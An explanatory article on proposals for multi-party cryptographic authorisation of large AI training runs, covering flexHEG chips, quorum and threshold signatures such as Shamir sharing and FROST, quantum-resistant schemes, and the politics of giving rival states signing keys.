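# Multi-party authorisation for dangerous AI actions: quorum signing, key custody and signatories from rival states

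## What is being authorised, and by whom

Multi-party authorisation requires several independent parties to approve an action before it can go ahead. A bank uses a simple form of it when two officers must approve a large transfer. Since about 2020, a few researchers have proposed the same kind of rule for dangerous uses of artificial intelligence. The parties would sign with cryptographic keys, and in some versions rival governments or international bodies would hold the keys.

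Suppose the owner of a data centre with a hundred thousand AI chips wants to start a very large training run, the weeks or months of computation in which an AI model learns from data. Five governments have agreed that no run of this size may start anywhere until four of them approve it. The owner sends all five a description of the run, including how much computation it will use, which data and what safety tests. Officials in each capital study the description, and those who approve sign it electronically. The owner loads the signatures into the data centre, where a small processor sealed in with each AI chip checks them. The chips stay idle until there are four valid signatures, whatever the owner or the local government wants, provided nobody has broken the seals.

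### Keys, signatures and quorums

Each government in the example is a signatory, meaning a person, body or state whose cryptographic signature counts towards an authorisation. A signatory needs two paired numbers. The private key is secret, far too long to guess, and used to make signatures. The public key is published so that anyone can check them. A computer works out each signature from the private key and the exact contents of the file, so a signature on one training plan can't be reused on another, and the check fails if the owner alters a single figure after the officials have signed. A valid signature proves that somebody used that private key on that file, but not that the right person used it, did so freely or understood the plan. Much of the dispute over these proposals comes from this limitation.

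The example uses a quorum rule, written k-of-n, which means that any k of n named signatories must sign before the action can go ahead. Any n − k + 1 signatories therefore hold a veto, the power to block an authorisation by withholding their signatures. That takes three signatories under 3-of-5, two under 4-of-5 and one under 5-of-5. A bloc, meaning a group of signatories that one government can direct or coerce together, may hold a veto that none of its members has alone. Under 4-of-5, for example, two governments that always act together can block any action. Raising k guards against unilateral misuse, which is a dangerous action by one state, company or person without the consent of others. It also makes deadlock more likely, where an action that should have gone ahead fails because signatures are refused or missing.

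### From shared passwords to sealed chips

An early version of the idea concerned laboratories more than states. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on keeping AI from endangering humanity's survival, describes "shareable execution control", which would give each party with a stake in an AI system control over part of its running. In its example, an Alpha Institute worries about the risks a Beta Institute might take with a new technology, so it gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for the same control over Beta's. The simplest tool *ARCHES* suggests is a program that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. It adds that the parties might not trust cryptography alone, because of hacking, and might prefer to hold physically separate pieces of the system. It also warns that if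 partners switch off their pieces too often, the system will not be worth sharing.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) imagined placing the lock in the AI chip rather than the program. The chip would begin a job only after every required party had signed it, using a multisignature (several complete signatures from separate keys, which the verifier counts). For a domestic scheme, they suggested that government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the "start switch". They cited permissive action links (locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until authorised people release it) as a precedent. The analogy is loose, since the people who release a state's weapons all answer to that state. Sastry and colleagues called their idea "speculative" and thought it might be justified "only in extreme scenarios".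 In their view, it could restrain lone actors but could also give enormous power to every party with a veto.

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for international signatories in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*. The fullest designs came the same year, in three linked reports that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers treaties and relations between states.

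A flexHEG device is an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor beside it. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this guarantee processor. It can issue signed statements about the chip's work, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the details. It can also enforce a set of rules that only authorised signatures can change, and block any computation that breaks them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key for signing statements, and may blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The design would be public, so that governments that distrust each other could inspect it. The proposal leaves open who sets the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

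### Five acts that need a signature

Most of these schemes use much the same cryptography, but they differ in what requires the signatories' approval, and therefore in what happens when the signatories don't respond.

In the opening example, the act being authorised is the start of a training run. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would carry out certain kinds of training only if one or more authorities had signed for that specific run, and they suggest all or a majority of some set of governments as one possible quorum. A simpler version needs only one approval. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that national regulators might in time pre-approve the largest runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If nobody signs, the run does not start, and the developer loses time and money,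 but no existing service is interrupted. The system must be able to recognise a large run, because an owner could otherwise present it as many small ones. The usual measure of size is the total number of arithmetic operations, and Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a way to count them in which each chip attaches a running tally to the data it passes on, so that the total is preserved when the work is spread over thousands of chips.

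A second group of proposals would require each chip to have an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, and the chip would stop or slow down without a current one. Petrie and colleagues explain that the licence has to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any message telling it to stop, but nobody can forge a renewal without the key. The guarantee processor would measure the time since the last licence with a secure clock or a counter. Licences could arrive by any channel, so the scheme would work even for chips with no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such offline licensing in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on dangerous training.

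The signatory for a licence could be the government of the country where the chip operates, or a group of states. If a licence needs every state's signature, any one state can shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign. If any one state's signature is enough, chips stop only when all the states refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends considering this second arrangement as a protection against abuse. Under either rule, withholding licences shuts down data centres that are already in use. To limit the disruption, Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted computing that no authority can revoke. A chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster, or run models that the authorities had earlier signed as safe.

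The flexHEG reports describe the signing procedure most fully for changes to the rules that chips enforce. In the basic arrangement of *International Security Applications*, the manufacturer installs the signatories' public keys when it assembles the device, and every signatory must sign each change. The signatories would probably be major states or groups of states, with smaller countries perhaps sharing one key as a bloc. *Technical Options* also allows any k-of-n threshold, with a supermajority for overhauling the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a figure within agreed limits. An update can also change the list of signatories for the next one.

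When the signatories cannot agree on a change, the old rules stay in force until they expire. Each ruleset has an expiry date, perhaps three months off, so that owners cannot avoid new rules by never installing them. A majority can extend the current rules, so one dissenter cannot force them to lapse. Without a majority, the chips stop or fall back on the baseline ruleset. A signatory that can veto rule changes can also block repairs. *International Security Applications* describes a state that secretly finds a flaw, frees its own chips from the rules, and then withholds its signature from any change that would restore the balance.

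Signatures could also control what happens to a trained model's weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and can usually strip out its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues would have the chips encrypt the weights before they leave the device, so that only particular other flexHEG devices can decrypt them. They concentrate on which machines get access, and say less about who signs for it. In practice the power would lie with whoever signs the ruleset or approves the receiving devices. Belfield gives the equivalent decision to regulators, who could hold back a risky model until independent tests satisfy them. If nobody signs, the weights stay locked where they are, which is safe but possibly very expensive for the developer. Releasing them by mistake is permanent, since no later signature can call back an unencrypted copy. Petrie and colleagues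 similarly worry about approving a model irrevocably, because its dangers may emerge long after its release.

The remaining act is a single high-stakes step by a system already in use, such as disabling part of an electricity grid. *ARCHES* comes closest to this, but its shared passwords control whether a program runs, not each action it takes. The signatories would presumably be the operators or a committee of overseers, and the system would not take the step without their signatures.

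FlexHEG is poorly suited to this job. As Petrie and colleagues concede, a chip searching for weaknesses in a computer system cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. A lock on single acts would therefore have to sit closer to where they take effect, for instance in the grid operator's own control equipment. Refusal is not always the safe default either, because a lock that stops an attack on the grid could also do harm by blocking an emergency repair while two overseers are asleep. On the related question of who may shut a system down, *ARCHES* says that some systems might require all the overseers to agree, while others might let any one of them do it.

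### How far the idea had come by April 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI and graded each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Ansari gave "multiparty cryptographic control of training runs" the lowest grade, speculative, which is reserved for concepts with no clear path to implementation, and reports that no prototype exists. The grade is one author's judgement and takes the more conservative reading wherever sources disagreed. It relies on work published between 2022 and April 2026, so it would miss anything a government or company had built in secret.

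Several components of multi-party authorisation are much closer to ready than the full system. *Technical Options* points out that phones and other consumer devices already accept only software updates that carry the manufacturer's signature. Requiring four of five signatures instead of one is a small change in the code. Checking a signature also takes little circuitry. Ansari cites a design that does it with about 40,000 transistors, on chips that have 80 billion. Licences that a chip must renew are rated closer to ready than shared control of training runs. They are rated near-term if they build on the security features of existing commercial chips, but as requiring R&D if they must withstand a hostile state with physical access to the hardware. Ansari repeats an estimate that on-chip controls in general would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take another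 four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

Most of the obstacles Ansari lists for multiparty control concern the signatories. Nobody had settled who would choose them, how they would create and manage their keys, how much their approval would delay the start of a training run, or what a data centre should do if one of them did not reply.

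## How quorum signing works

The cryptography is the oldest and best understood part of these proposals. A chip can enforce a 4-of-5 rule in two ways. With a multisignature, it stores five public keys and counts the signatures. With a threshold signature, it stores one public key and checks one signature that four governments have made together. Each government holds a key share, which is one piece of a private key that nobody holds whole. Threshold signing is harder than counting signatures, and it builds on a way of splitting a secret.

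### Splitting a secret

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose three governments want to share the secret number 11 so that any two of them can recover it. A dealer they all trust picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line f(x) = 11 + 5x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Government 1 receives the line's height at x = 1, Government 2 at x = 2 and Government 3 at x = 3. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Government 1 gets 11 + 5 = 16, Government 2 gets 11 + 10 = 21, which becomes 4, and Government 3 gets 11 + 15 = 26, which becomes 9.

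If Governments 1 and 3 pool their shares, they can work back to the height at position 0. The height changes from 16 at position 1 to 9 at position 3. This change of −7 is 10 modulo 17, or 5 for each of the two steps. The height at position 0 is therefore 16 − 5 = 11.

On its own, Government 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16, and if the secret were 3, the slope would be 13. Each of the seventeen possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so each secret is as likely as it was before. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

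Larger quorums need curves instead of lines. Three points determine a parabola and four determine a cubic, so a 4-of-5 scheme hides the secret in a cubic and gives out five points on it. Real systems replace 17 with a much larger prime, typically one with more than seventy digits.

Shamir's scheme protects a key in storage but not in use. To sign a file, two of the governments would have to bring their shares to one computer, which would rebuild the key. Whoever controls that computer could copy the key and later sign anything without a quorum. The dealer who split the key has been able to do the same from the start. A company might accept this risk on a machine in its own vault, but rival governments would first have to agree on whose machine to use.

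### Making a key that nobody has seen

The dealer is the easier of the two weaknesses to remove. Signatories who rely on a dealer have to trust it to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them after handing out the shares (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*). The same paper mentions an alternative, distributed key generation, in which every signatory acts as a dealer for part of the key.

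In the example, Government 1 secretly picks the line 4 + 9x, Government 2 picks 2 + 3x and Government 3 picks 5 + 10x. Each works out the height of its own line at all three positions, keeps the height for its own position and sends each of the other two to the government at that position. Government 1 then has 13 from its own line, 5 from Government 2 and 15 from Government 3. These add up to 33, which is 16 modulo 17. Government 2 similarly gets 4 and Government 3 gets 9. The three lines add up to 11 + 5x modulo 17, so the shares are the same as before, but this time nobody has written down the 11.

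A dishonest government could send out heights that don't all lie on one line, and the shares would later fail to combine. To catch this, each government also publishes disguised versions of its line's two numbers, made with the same one-way operation that turns a private key into a public key. The others can check the heights they received against these disguised numbers without learning the originals. Connolly and colleagues describe this test for a single dealer, and require recipients to stop if it fails or if they have received different versions of the published values. Combining the disguised starting heights of all the lines gives the group's public key, which goes into the chips.

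### Signing without rebuilding the key

FROST is a protocol that lets holders of key shares sign together without moving the shares. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg designed it in 2020. A research group of the Internet Research Task Force produced the 2024 specification, which is a reference document rather than an official internet standard.

The protocol produces Schnorr signatures, which rely on a one-way operation that turns a secret number into a public value. The public value is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret number from it on an ordinary computer. Combining the public values of two secret numbers gives the public value of their sum.

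To sign a file, a single signatory with private key s picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computes its public counterpart R. The signatory then feeds R, the public key and the file into a hash function, which reduces any amount of data to a short, unpredictable number, here c. The signature consists of R and z = r + c × s. Anyone can check this equation using R and the public key, without knowing r or s. Because r is secret, z does not reveal s.

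In FROST, several signatories each contribute part of r and part of s. A coordinator, which can be any computer, passes messages between them and never handles a secret.

In round one, each signatory taking part generates two nonces and sends their public counterparts to the coordinator. In round two, the coordinator sends everyone the file and the full list of counterparts. Each signatory checks that its own counterparts are on the list and that it is willing to sign the file. It then combines its two nonces into one, using a factor that depends on the file, the public key and the whole list. This ties the signatory's answer to this file and this group, and blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier protocols of this kind. The signatory then computes c, multiplies it by its key share and a multiplier, adds the result to its combined nonce, and sends the total to the coordinator as its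 answer. It must then delete both nonces. The coordinator adds up the answers to get z.

The multiplier makes the shares add up to the key. It depends only on which signatories are taking part, and for Governments 1 and 3 in the example the multipliers are 10 and 8. For any line a + bx, 10 times the height at position 1 plus 8 times the height at position 3 is 18a + 34b, which equals a modulo 17. Suppose the mixed nonces are 6 and 13 and c is 3, with all sums again taken modulo 17. Government 1 answers 6 + 3 × 10 × 16, which is 10, and Government 3 answers 13 + 3 × 8 × 9, which is 8. Their total is 1. A single signatory with the whole key, 11, and the combined nonce, 6 + 13 = 2, would have answered 2 + 3 × 11, which is also 1. The chip therefore receives an ordinary signature, and no computer has ever held the whole key.

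FROST has some awkward features for governments. A signatory that reuses its nonces can expose its key share, because an outsider with enough answers made with the same nonces can solve for it. Every signatory that joins a session must finish it. The coordinator can identify a signatory that sends a false answer by checking each answer, but the people running the system have to notice if one goes silent. In either case, they must start again without that signatory. Connolly and colleagues point to an add-on protocol, ROAST, that lets signing continue despite such failures, although no protocol can produce a signature when fewer than k signatories are willing to sign.

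The security proofs for FROST show that an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to k − 1 signatories cannot forge a valid signature on a file that no honest signatory has agreed to sign. Under 4-of-5, three governments working together could not forge one. The proofs assume that the signatories created and distributed their shares safely, that their nonces are unpredictable, that the hash function has no exploitable pattern and that nobody can reverse the one-way operation. They also assume that the attacker controls no more than k − 1 signatories, and a single flaw in software that four governments share would break that assumption.

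### Making stolen shares useless

A thief might steal shares one at a time over many years, first in one capital and then in another. Signatories can guard against this by refreshing their shares, which changes every share but not the key.

The signatories change their shares by adding a random line that is zero at x = 0. As in key generation, each signatory contributes part of the line, so nobody knows all of it. If the contributions add up to 6x, Government 1 adds 6 to its share, Government 2 adds 12 and Government 3 adds 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The shares change from 16, 4 and 9 to 5, 16 and 10. They now lie on the line 11 + 11x, which still starts at 11. A thief who stole Government 1's old share, 16, and later steals Government 3's new share, 10, can draw a line through the two points, but it starts at 2 instead of 11. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update.

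Refreshing works only if the signatories delete their old shares and the thief doesn't take k shares between one refresh and the next. How often they should refresh depends on how fast a thief could move from one signatory to another. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), which invites cryptographers to submit schemes to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires them to discuss how their schemes would recover from this kind of attack.

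### Counting signatures or combining them

Threshold signatures are small, which is useful for a blockchain because it stores every signature permanently on thousands of computers. With Ed25519 keys, a common type, a FROST signature is 64 bytes however many signatories took part, while four separate signatures total 256 bytes. The difference would hardly matter for an AI chip that checks one authorisation a week, or one per training run.

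Timing matters more to governments. With a multisignature, each government can sign when it is ready, in any order, and email its signature. With FROST, the same group must complete both rounds, and if one member drops out between them, the rest have to start again.

A multisignature also makes public which governments approved. A FROST signature looks the same whichever four of the five made it, though the coordinator and the participants know who signed. Some governments might prefer this anonymity, but after an accident the public could not tell from the signature who had approved the training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that it may be useful to have evidence of who signed an update and who did not. Separate signatures make it trivial to prove that a government signed, but proving that it did not sign is harder under either system and would probably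 take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key.

The two methods also differ in how they replace a signatory. With a multisignature, every chip needs an update that removes the old public key and adds the new one, which is slow, but anyone can inspect the new list. With a threshold signature, the remaining holders can run a version of the refresh that gives the newcomer a share and leaves out the departing government. The chips need no update because the public key stays the same. For the same reason, they could not detect it if four governments secretly gave an ally a share or lowered the quorum from four to three. And if four members of the old group had all kept their old shares, they could still sign.

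Separate keys also make it simpler to require different quorums for different acts. The same five public keys can serve every quorum, whereas a threshold scheme would need a separate shared key for each.

Counting separate signatures therefore seems the better choice for a handful of states that don't trust each other. Threshold signing could still help inside each state. A government might split its own key among a ministry, a regulator and a court, so that no single office could sign for the country. The chip would then count one ordinary signature per government, however the government produced it.

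### From the request to the chip

The owner who needs four of five governments to approve a training run has to submit the request as a precise file, because the signatures cover only what the file contains. It might specify the data centre, its chips, a ceiling of 3 × 10^26 operations, the training data and the safety tests. If it left out the ceiling, the owner could use the same signatures to train a model ten times larger.

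The file also needs an expiry date and a serial number. A signature stays valid indefinitely, so without an expiry date the owner could save an approval and use it three years later, when the same amount of computation might produce a far more dangerous model. Without a serial number, the owner could use one approval for a second run, which is known as a replay. The chips would record the serial numbers they accept and reject any repeats. A chip in another building would not have this record, which is a further reason for the file to name the chips it covers.

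Each government signs a hash of the file, and the owner loads the file and the signatures into the data centre.

*Technical Options* includes a short program for the next step. James Petrie and Onni Aarne wrote it for changes to a chip's rules, but it would work equally well for training runs. The guarantee processor itself computes the file's hash, then goes through the signatures one at a time. It ignores any signature from a name that is not on its list of signatories, and any from a signatory it has already counted, so one government cannot fill the quorum by signing four times. It tests each remaining signature against the public key stored for that name. If the signature is valid, the processor counts that signatory, and once the count reaches k, it accepts the file. A fake signature in France's name would fail the test, and France's real signature could still be counted.

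The program counts names, so if the list contained the same public key under two names, the key's owner would count twice. It also doesn't check for an expiry date or a serial number. Other parts of the design in *Technical Options* handle time and versions. A chip with rollback protection keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older software, so the owner cannot reinstall a set of rules that the signatories have since replaced. Each operating licence can also state the oldest ruleset it will work with, which forces owners to install updates before they can renew. If a chip measures time by counting its own working cycles, the owner could leave it idle and save up permitted use for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a partial remedy. For data centres that stay off the internet for security, they suggest one-way links that let licences in but no data out.

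If an approval names specific chips, the signatories can treat owners differently. They can stop one data centre without affecting the rest, but they can also favour their friends. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones, Buterin proposes licences that prevent this selective treatment. Industrial AI chips would stop unless they received three signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signed file would not mention any particular chip, so the same three signatures would allow all of these chips worldwide to run for another week.

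Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, with no exemptions for armed forces or favoured companies. Exemptions would be much harder to grant than under a pause that rests on law alone, because the signature that allows one chip to run allows every chip to run. The drawback is that the signatories cannot shut down one offender without shutting down everyone else.

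The all-or-nothing rule also has a gap. The three bodies could sign in secret and give the signatures to a single country, whose chips would run while other countries' chips stopped. Buterin suggests an optional safeguard that would close this gap. Chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing anything else, that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where anyone could copy them. This safeguard looks essential if the proposal is to treat rival states equally.

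### Keys that must outlast quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could reverse the one-way operation behind FROST and work out the private key from the public key. Connolly and colleagues state that FROST does not protect against this. An attacker could then forge new approvals for chips that still trust the old public keys, including an update that replaced the whole list of signatories. Past signatures would do no harm, since those training runs would be over. The signatories would have to change the keys before such a computer existed. *Technical Options* cites an estimate that a generation of AI chips remains useful for the most advanced work for about three to four years after its successor appears, so chips may have to trust the same keys for some time. *Technical Options* recommends quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

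Multisignatures can already use ML-DSA, which NIST published in 2024 as its main standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. A chip could store five ML-DSA public keys and count signatures as before. Four signatures, at roughly 3.3 kilobytes each, would total about 13 kilobytes, which is still very little for a data centre.

Threshold signatures with ML-DSA are much harder. An ML-DSA signature is valid only if the numbers in it stay small, and the multipliers that recombine Shamir shares can be very large. The signing procedure also discards attempts that might leak information about the key and tries again, which is hard for a group to do without revealing the discarded attempts. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes the shortcomings of earlier solutions. One masked the large multipliers with random noise, which increased the signatures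 to about 17 kilobytes, five times the normal size. Others produced signatures that standard software could not check. For quorums of 9 to 32, no known scheme produced signatures of the standard size and format with an acceptable success rate. A quorum of four or five governments would be below that range.

In *TALUS*, Kao and Chang (2026) claim to have a scheme that works for any number of parties and produces signatures that pass an unmodified ML-DSA check. One version takes a single round but relies on a sealed area inside a processor, which rival governments would have to trust. The other takes two rounds and needs no such hardware, but it assumes most of the parties are honest. With five governments, it could therefore withstand at most two conspirators, whereas FROST under a 4-of-5 rule could withstand three.

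Kao and Chang also prove that if one of these schemes reveals the sum of the signatories' nonces, an attacker can recover the key after about 2^30 (roughly a billion) signatures. A group that signed once a week would take about twenty million years to reach that number, but it would take only about two years if it signed a separate weekly licence for each of ten million chips. Signing one file for all the chips, as Buterin proposes, would avoid the problem.

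None of these schemes is a standard yet. In January 2026, NIST published a call, written by Brandão and Peralta, for threshold schemes whose output can be used in place of that of ordinary schemes. By the autumn, NIST had received 60 preliminary descriptions over three rounds, with the last talks running from 30 September to 13 October. Three of the descriptions concern threshold ML-DSA: Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. The Mithril and TALUS teams have declared patents or pending patents, which could complicate a design that every signatory is meant to inspect and build freely. Two other entries use hash-based signatures, whose security depends only on hash functions. The full submissions, with working code and test results, were still to come, and NIST had said it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round of talks.

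Brandão and Peralta promise a public analysis and a report on the submissions, possibly with recommendations for later work, but no standard. Some entries build on signature types that are still unfinished. One uses HAWK, a candidate in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, and NIST expects that round to last about two years. A chip designed in 2026 would not have to wait for this work if it can count ordinary ML-DSA signatures. Each government could then begin with a single private key and later split the signing among its own offices, without changing how the chip checks the result.

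## The case for signatories from rival states

A chip would count five valid signatures the same way whether they came from one country or from five rival governments, but people who want rivals among the signatories think a purely domestic quorum would fail when it mattered most. A leader determined to train a dangerous system could order or bully five domestic offices into signing, but could not give orders to a foreign government. A rival also has a strong motive to read the request carefully, because it could be the target of whatever the training run produces. A domestic quorum would be much easier to set up, since a government could hand keys to a regulator, a court, a university and two ministries without a treaty.

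### Rules that bind armed forces

Buterin's essay *d/acc* belongs to a broader programme of building technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Before 2025, he had not proposed a specific way to slow down dangerous AI. He writes that the best objection to the programme came from AI safety researchers, who thought superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be only six years away, which would leave too little time to build the defences he had in mind. He therefore asked which regulations he would support if the danger was great and the time short.

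Buterin's first choice is legal liability, which could fall on the people who use, supply or develop an AI system, or on the owners of equipment that it hacks. But liability does little to restrain actors who are above the law, and Buterin believes that armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. He points to the past half-century of biological research, in which he says militaries did frightening things and easily made mistakes, and to the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. Any safety law would by default exempt the armed forces of the government that passed it, along with the companies that work closely with them.

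Buterin's weekly signatures would close this loophole because they would authorise either every industrial AI chip, including the army's, or none. All three international bodies must sign, so a single civilian body could stop the chips by refusing to sign, even if soldiers ran the other two.

Buterin also wants the limits to fall equally on rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept a cap on its computing. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power. If there must be limits, he would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing" and do the hard work of getting rivals to cooperate. He similarly objects to export controls on chips because they assume that one side is trustworthy and the other is not.

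Buterin likes the scheme partly because it would burden developers little until an emergency. It would also exempt laptops, and he expects the nuisance of getting a weekly signature to discourage anyone from extending it to them. He thinks it would stay effective longer than rules based on training cost. California's SB-1047, a bill debated in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Even so, he calls the scheme a stopgap, because work that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

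The weakest part of the proposal is the choice of signatories. Buterin does not name the three bodies, and his own essay gives a reason to worry about them. He blames centralised judgement for the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air. The WHO is a major international body with no military ties, which is the sort of signatory his rule calls for. A second body might have corrected its mistake, but under a 3-of-3 rule, signatories can correct one another only by refusing to sign.

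His claim about armed forces is also open to dispute. A private company will probably build superintelligence, possibly in partnership with government agencies, according to the commentary on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Perhaps one to ten people would then control the superintelligence. A national regulator could restrain a company without foreign help, so on this view the need for rival signatories depends on how closely the company works with its government. If the government is a partner, Buterin's worry about exemptions still applies.

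### A guarantee for the state that is falling behind

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, starts from what governments fear about each other. A small lead in AI could speed up the leader's research and widen the lead until the other side could no longer catch up. The leader might eventually find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. A country that is strong today but expects to be weak in ten years might therefore use military force while it still has the advantage.

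The leading state could promise not to exploit its position, but it could break the promise once it was strong enough. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Aarne and Petrie think quorum signing could ease it. If new rules need every major state's signature, the leader cannot rewrite them on its own. It could still escape by making new chips without the restrictions, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie note that no country could make the most advanced chips alone in 2025, and suggest states might deliberately keep it that way.

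A more forceful version would give each bloc a veto over the others' AI work. The simplest way is to let each bloc refuse to renew the others' operating licences. A narrower veto would cover only large new deployments or training runs that advance the frontier, but it would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use either veto regularly, but a lagging state could threaten to use one to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They call the veto a "less explosive" variant of a proposal in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

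The leader's reasons for agreeing are less clear. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that they are asking it to give up a very large technological advantage. It would much rather make a narrower promise, such as not to develop anything that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. The lagging state has good reason to refuse, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it would be too far behind to respond. It would do better to bargain early, while it still has military and economic leverage. A deal therefore seems most likely in the fairly short period after both sides have become frightened of AI but before either has a commanding lead. Aarne and Petrie also model whether the two sides would keep to the deal, and find that this depends on how much each values winning.

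Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because a majority could turn on one member. Under a 4-of-5 quorum, four governments could write a rule that slows down the kind of chip or model the fifth relies on, whether out of political hostility or to make the fifth share its technology. Since no technical test can establish whether a rule is neutral, they expect every major state to insist on a veto. They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, because it could stop that state from accumulating too much power. Governments might accept this if they were unsure which of them it would be used against.

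If every government must sign, a training run can go ahead only if the most cautious government is satisfied, but a new restriction can take effect only if the most relaxed government thinks it is necessary. Aarne and Petrie recognise the effect on restrictions, and add that a larger group is likely to include a more relaxed government and will take longer to agree. Their consensus rule protects states from abusive restrictions, but it would not by itself stop a dangerous training run that the existing rules allow. Stopping one would require a signature for the run itself or, as in Buterin's scheme, a licence for the chips.

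### Which rivals

Aarne and Petrie do not say which states would hold keys. MIRI's draft treaty names two rivals, the United States and China, as the only initial members of its Executive Council, because they are well ahead of everyone else in AI. Other countries could join the treaty, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says the council might never add members.

The council would appoint the head of a technical body, set its budget and approve inspections at short notice. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold that Belfield uses. This would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored, and the developer would have to report its code, data and expected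 computation. According to MIRI, both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would also have to approve such a run.

This amounts to a 2-of-2 quorum with one signatory from each rival, although inspectors would approve runs in person instead of governments signing with keys. The technical body could also pause a run after it had started. The strictest part of the treaty bans ordinary training above the upper threshold, regardless of whether anyone approves the run. The two countries would have to agree to change that limit, except that the head of the technical body could make emergency adjustments lasting up to thirty days without the council's approval. Either country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice.

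The draft's argument for including both rivals is that if owners merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a treaty, and proposes building up to it in stages.

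*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, argues that the power to restrict the most dangerous AI systems should belong to a body that extends beyond any one alliance. Ryan was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had called in June 2026 for a coalition of democracies to coordinate AI regulation and keep advanced chips from adversaries. Ryan objects that such a coalition could not see into the places where trust is lowest and inspection is most needed, and that countries outside it would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. Under his proposal, the United Nations would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks, many of them poor, would have a central place in setting standards. He does not say how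 this body would vote or whether it would hold keys.

Ryan relies on an analogy with nuclear institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections included rivals from the start, which shows that hostile governments can agree to be inspected by a common body. But the agency does not hold a key to anyone's reactor, and the treaty left the recognised nuclear powers in sole control of their weapons. The analogy is therefore a much weaker precedent for giving rivals a veto than for bringing them into one system of inspection.

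Two other sources discuss the politics more than who the signatories should be. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* presents flexHEG chips as a way to enforce any rules a multilateral process produces, including rules devised after the chips are made. Before a US–China meeting on AI planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that an arrangement to slow frontier development would require "mutual self-interest", not mutual trust. It warned that important groups might ignore the idea until at least one of the two governments took it up.

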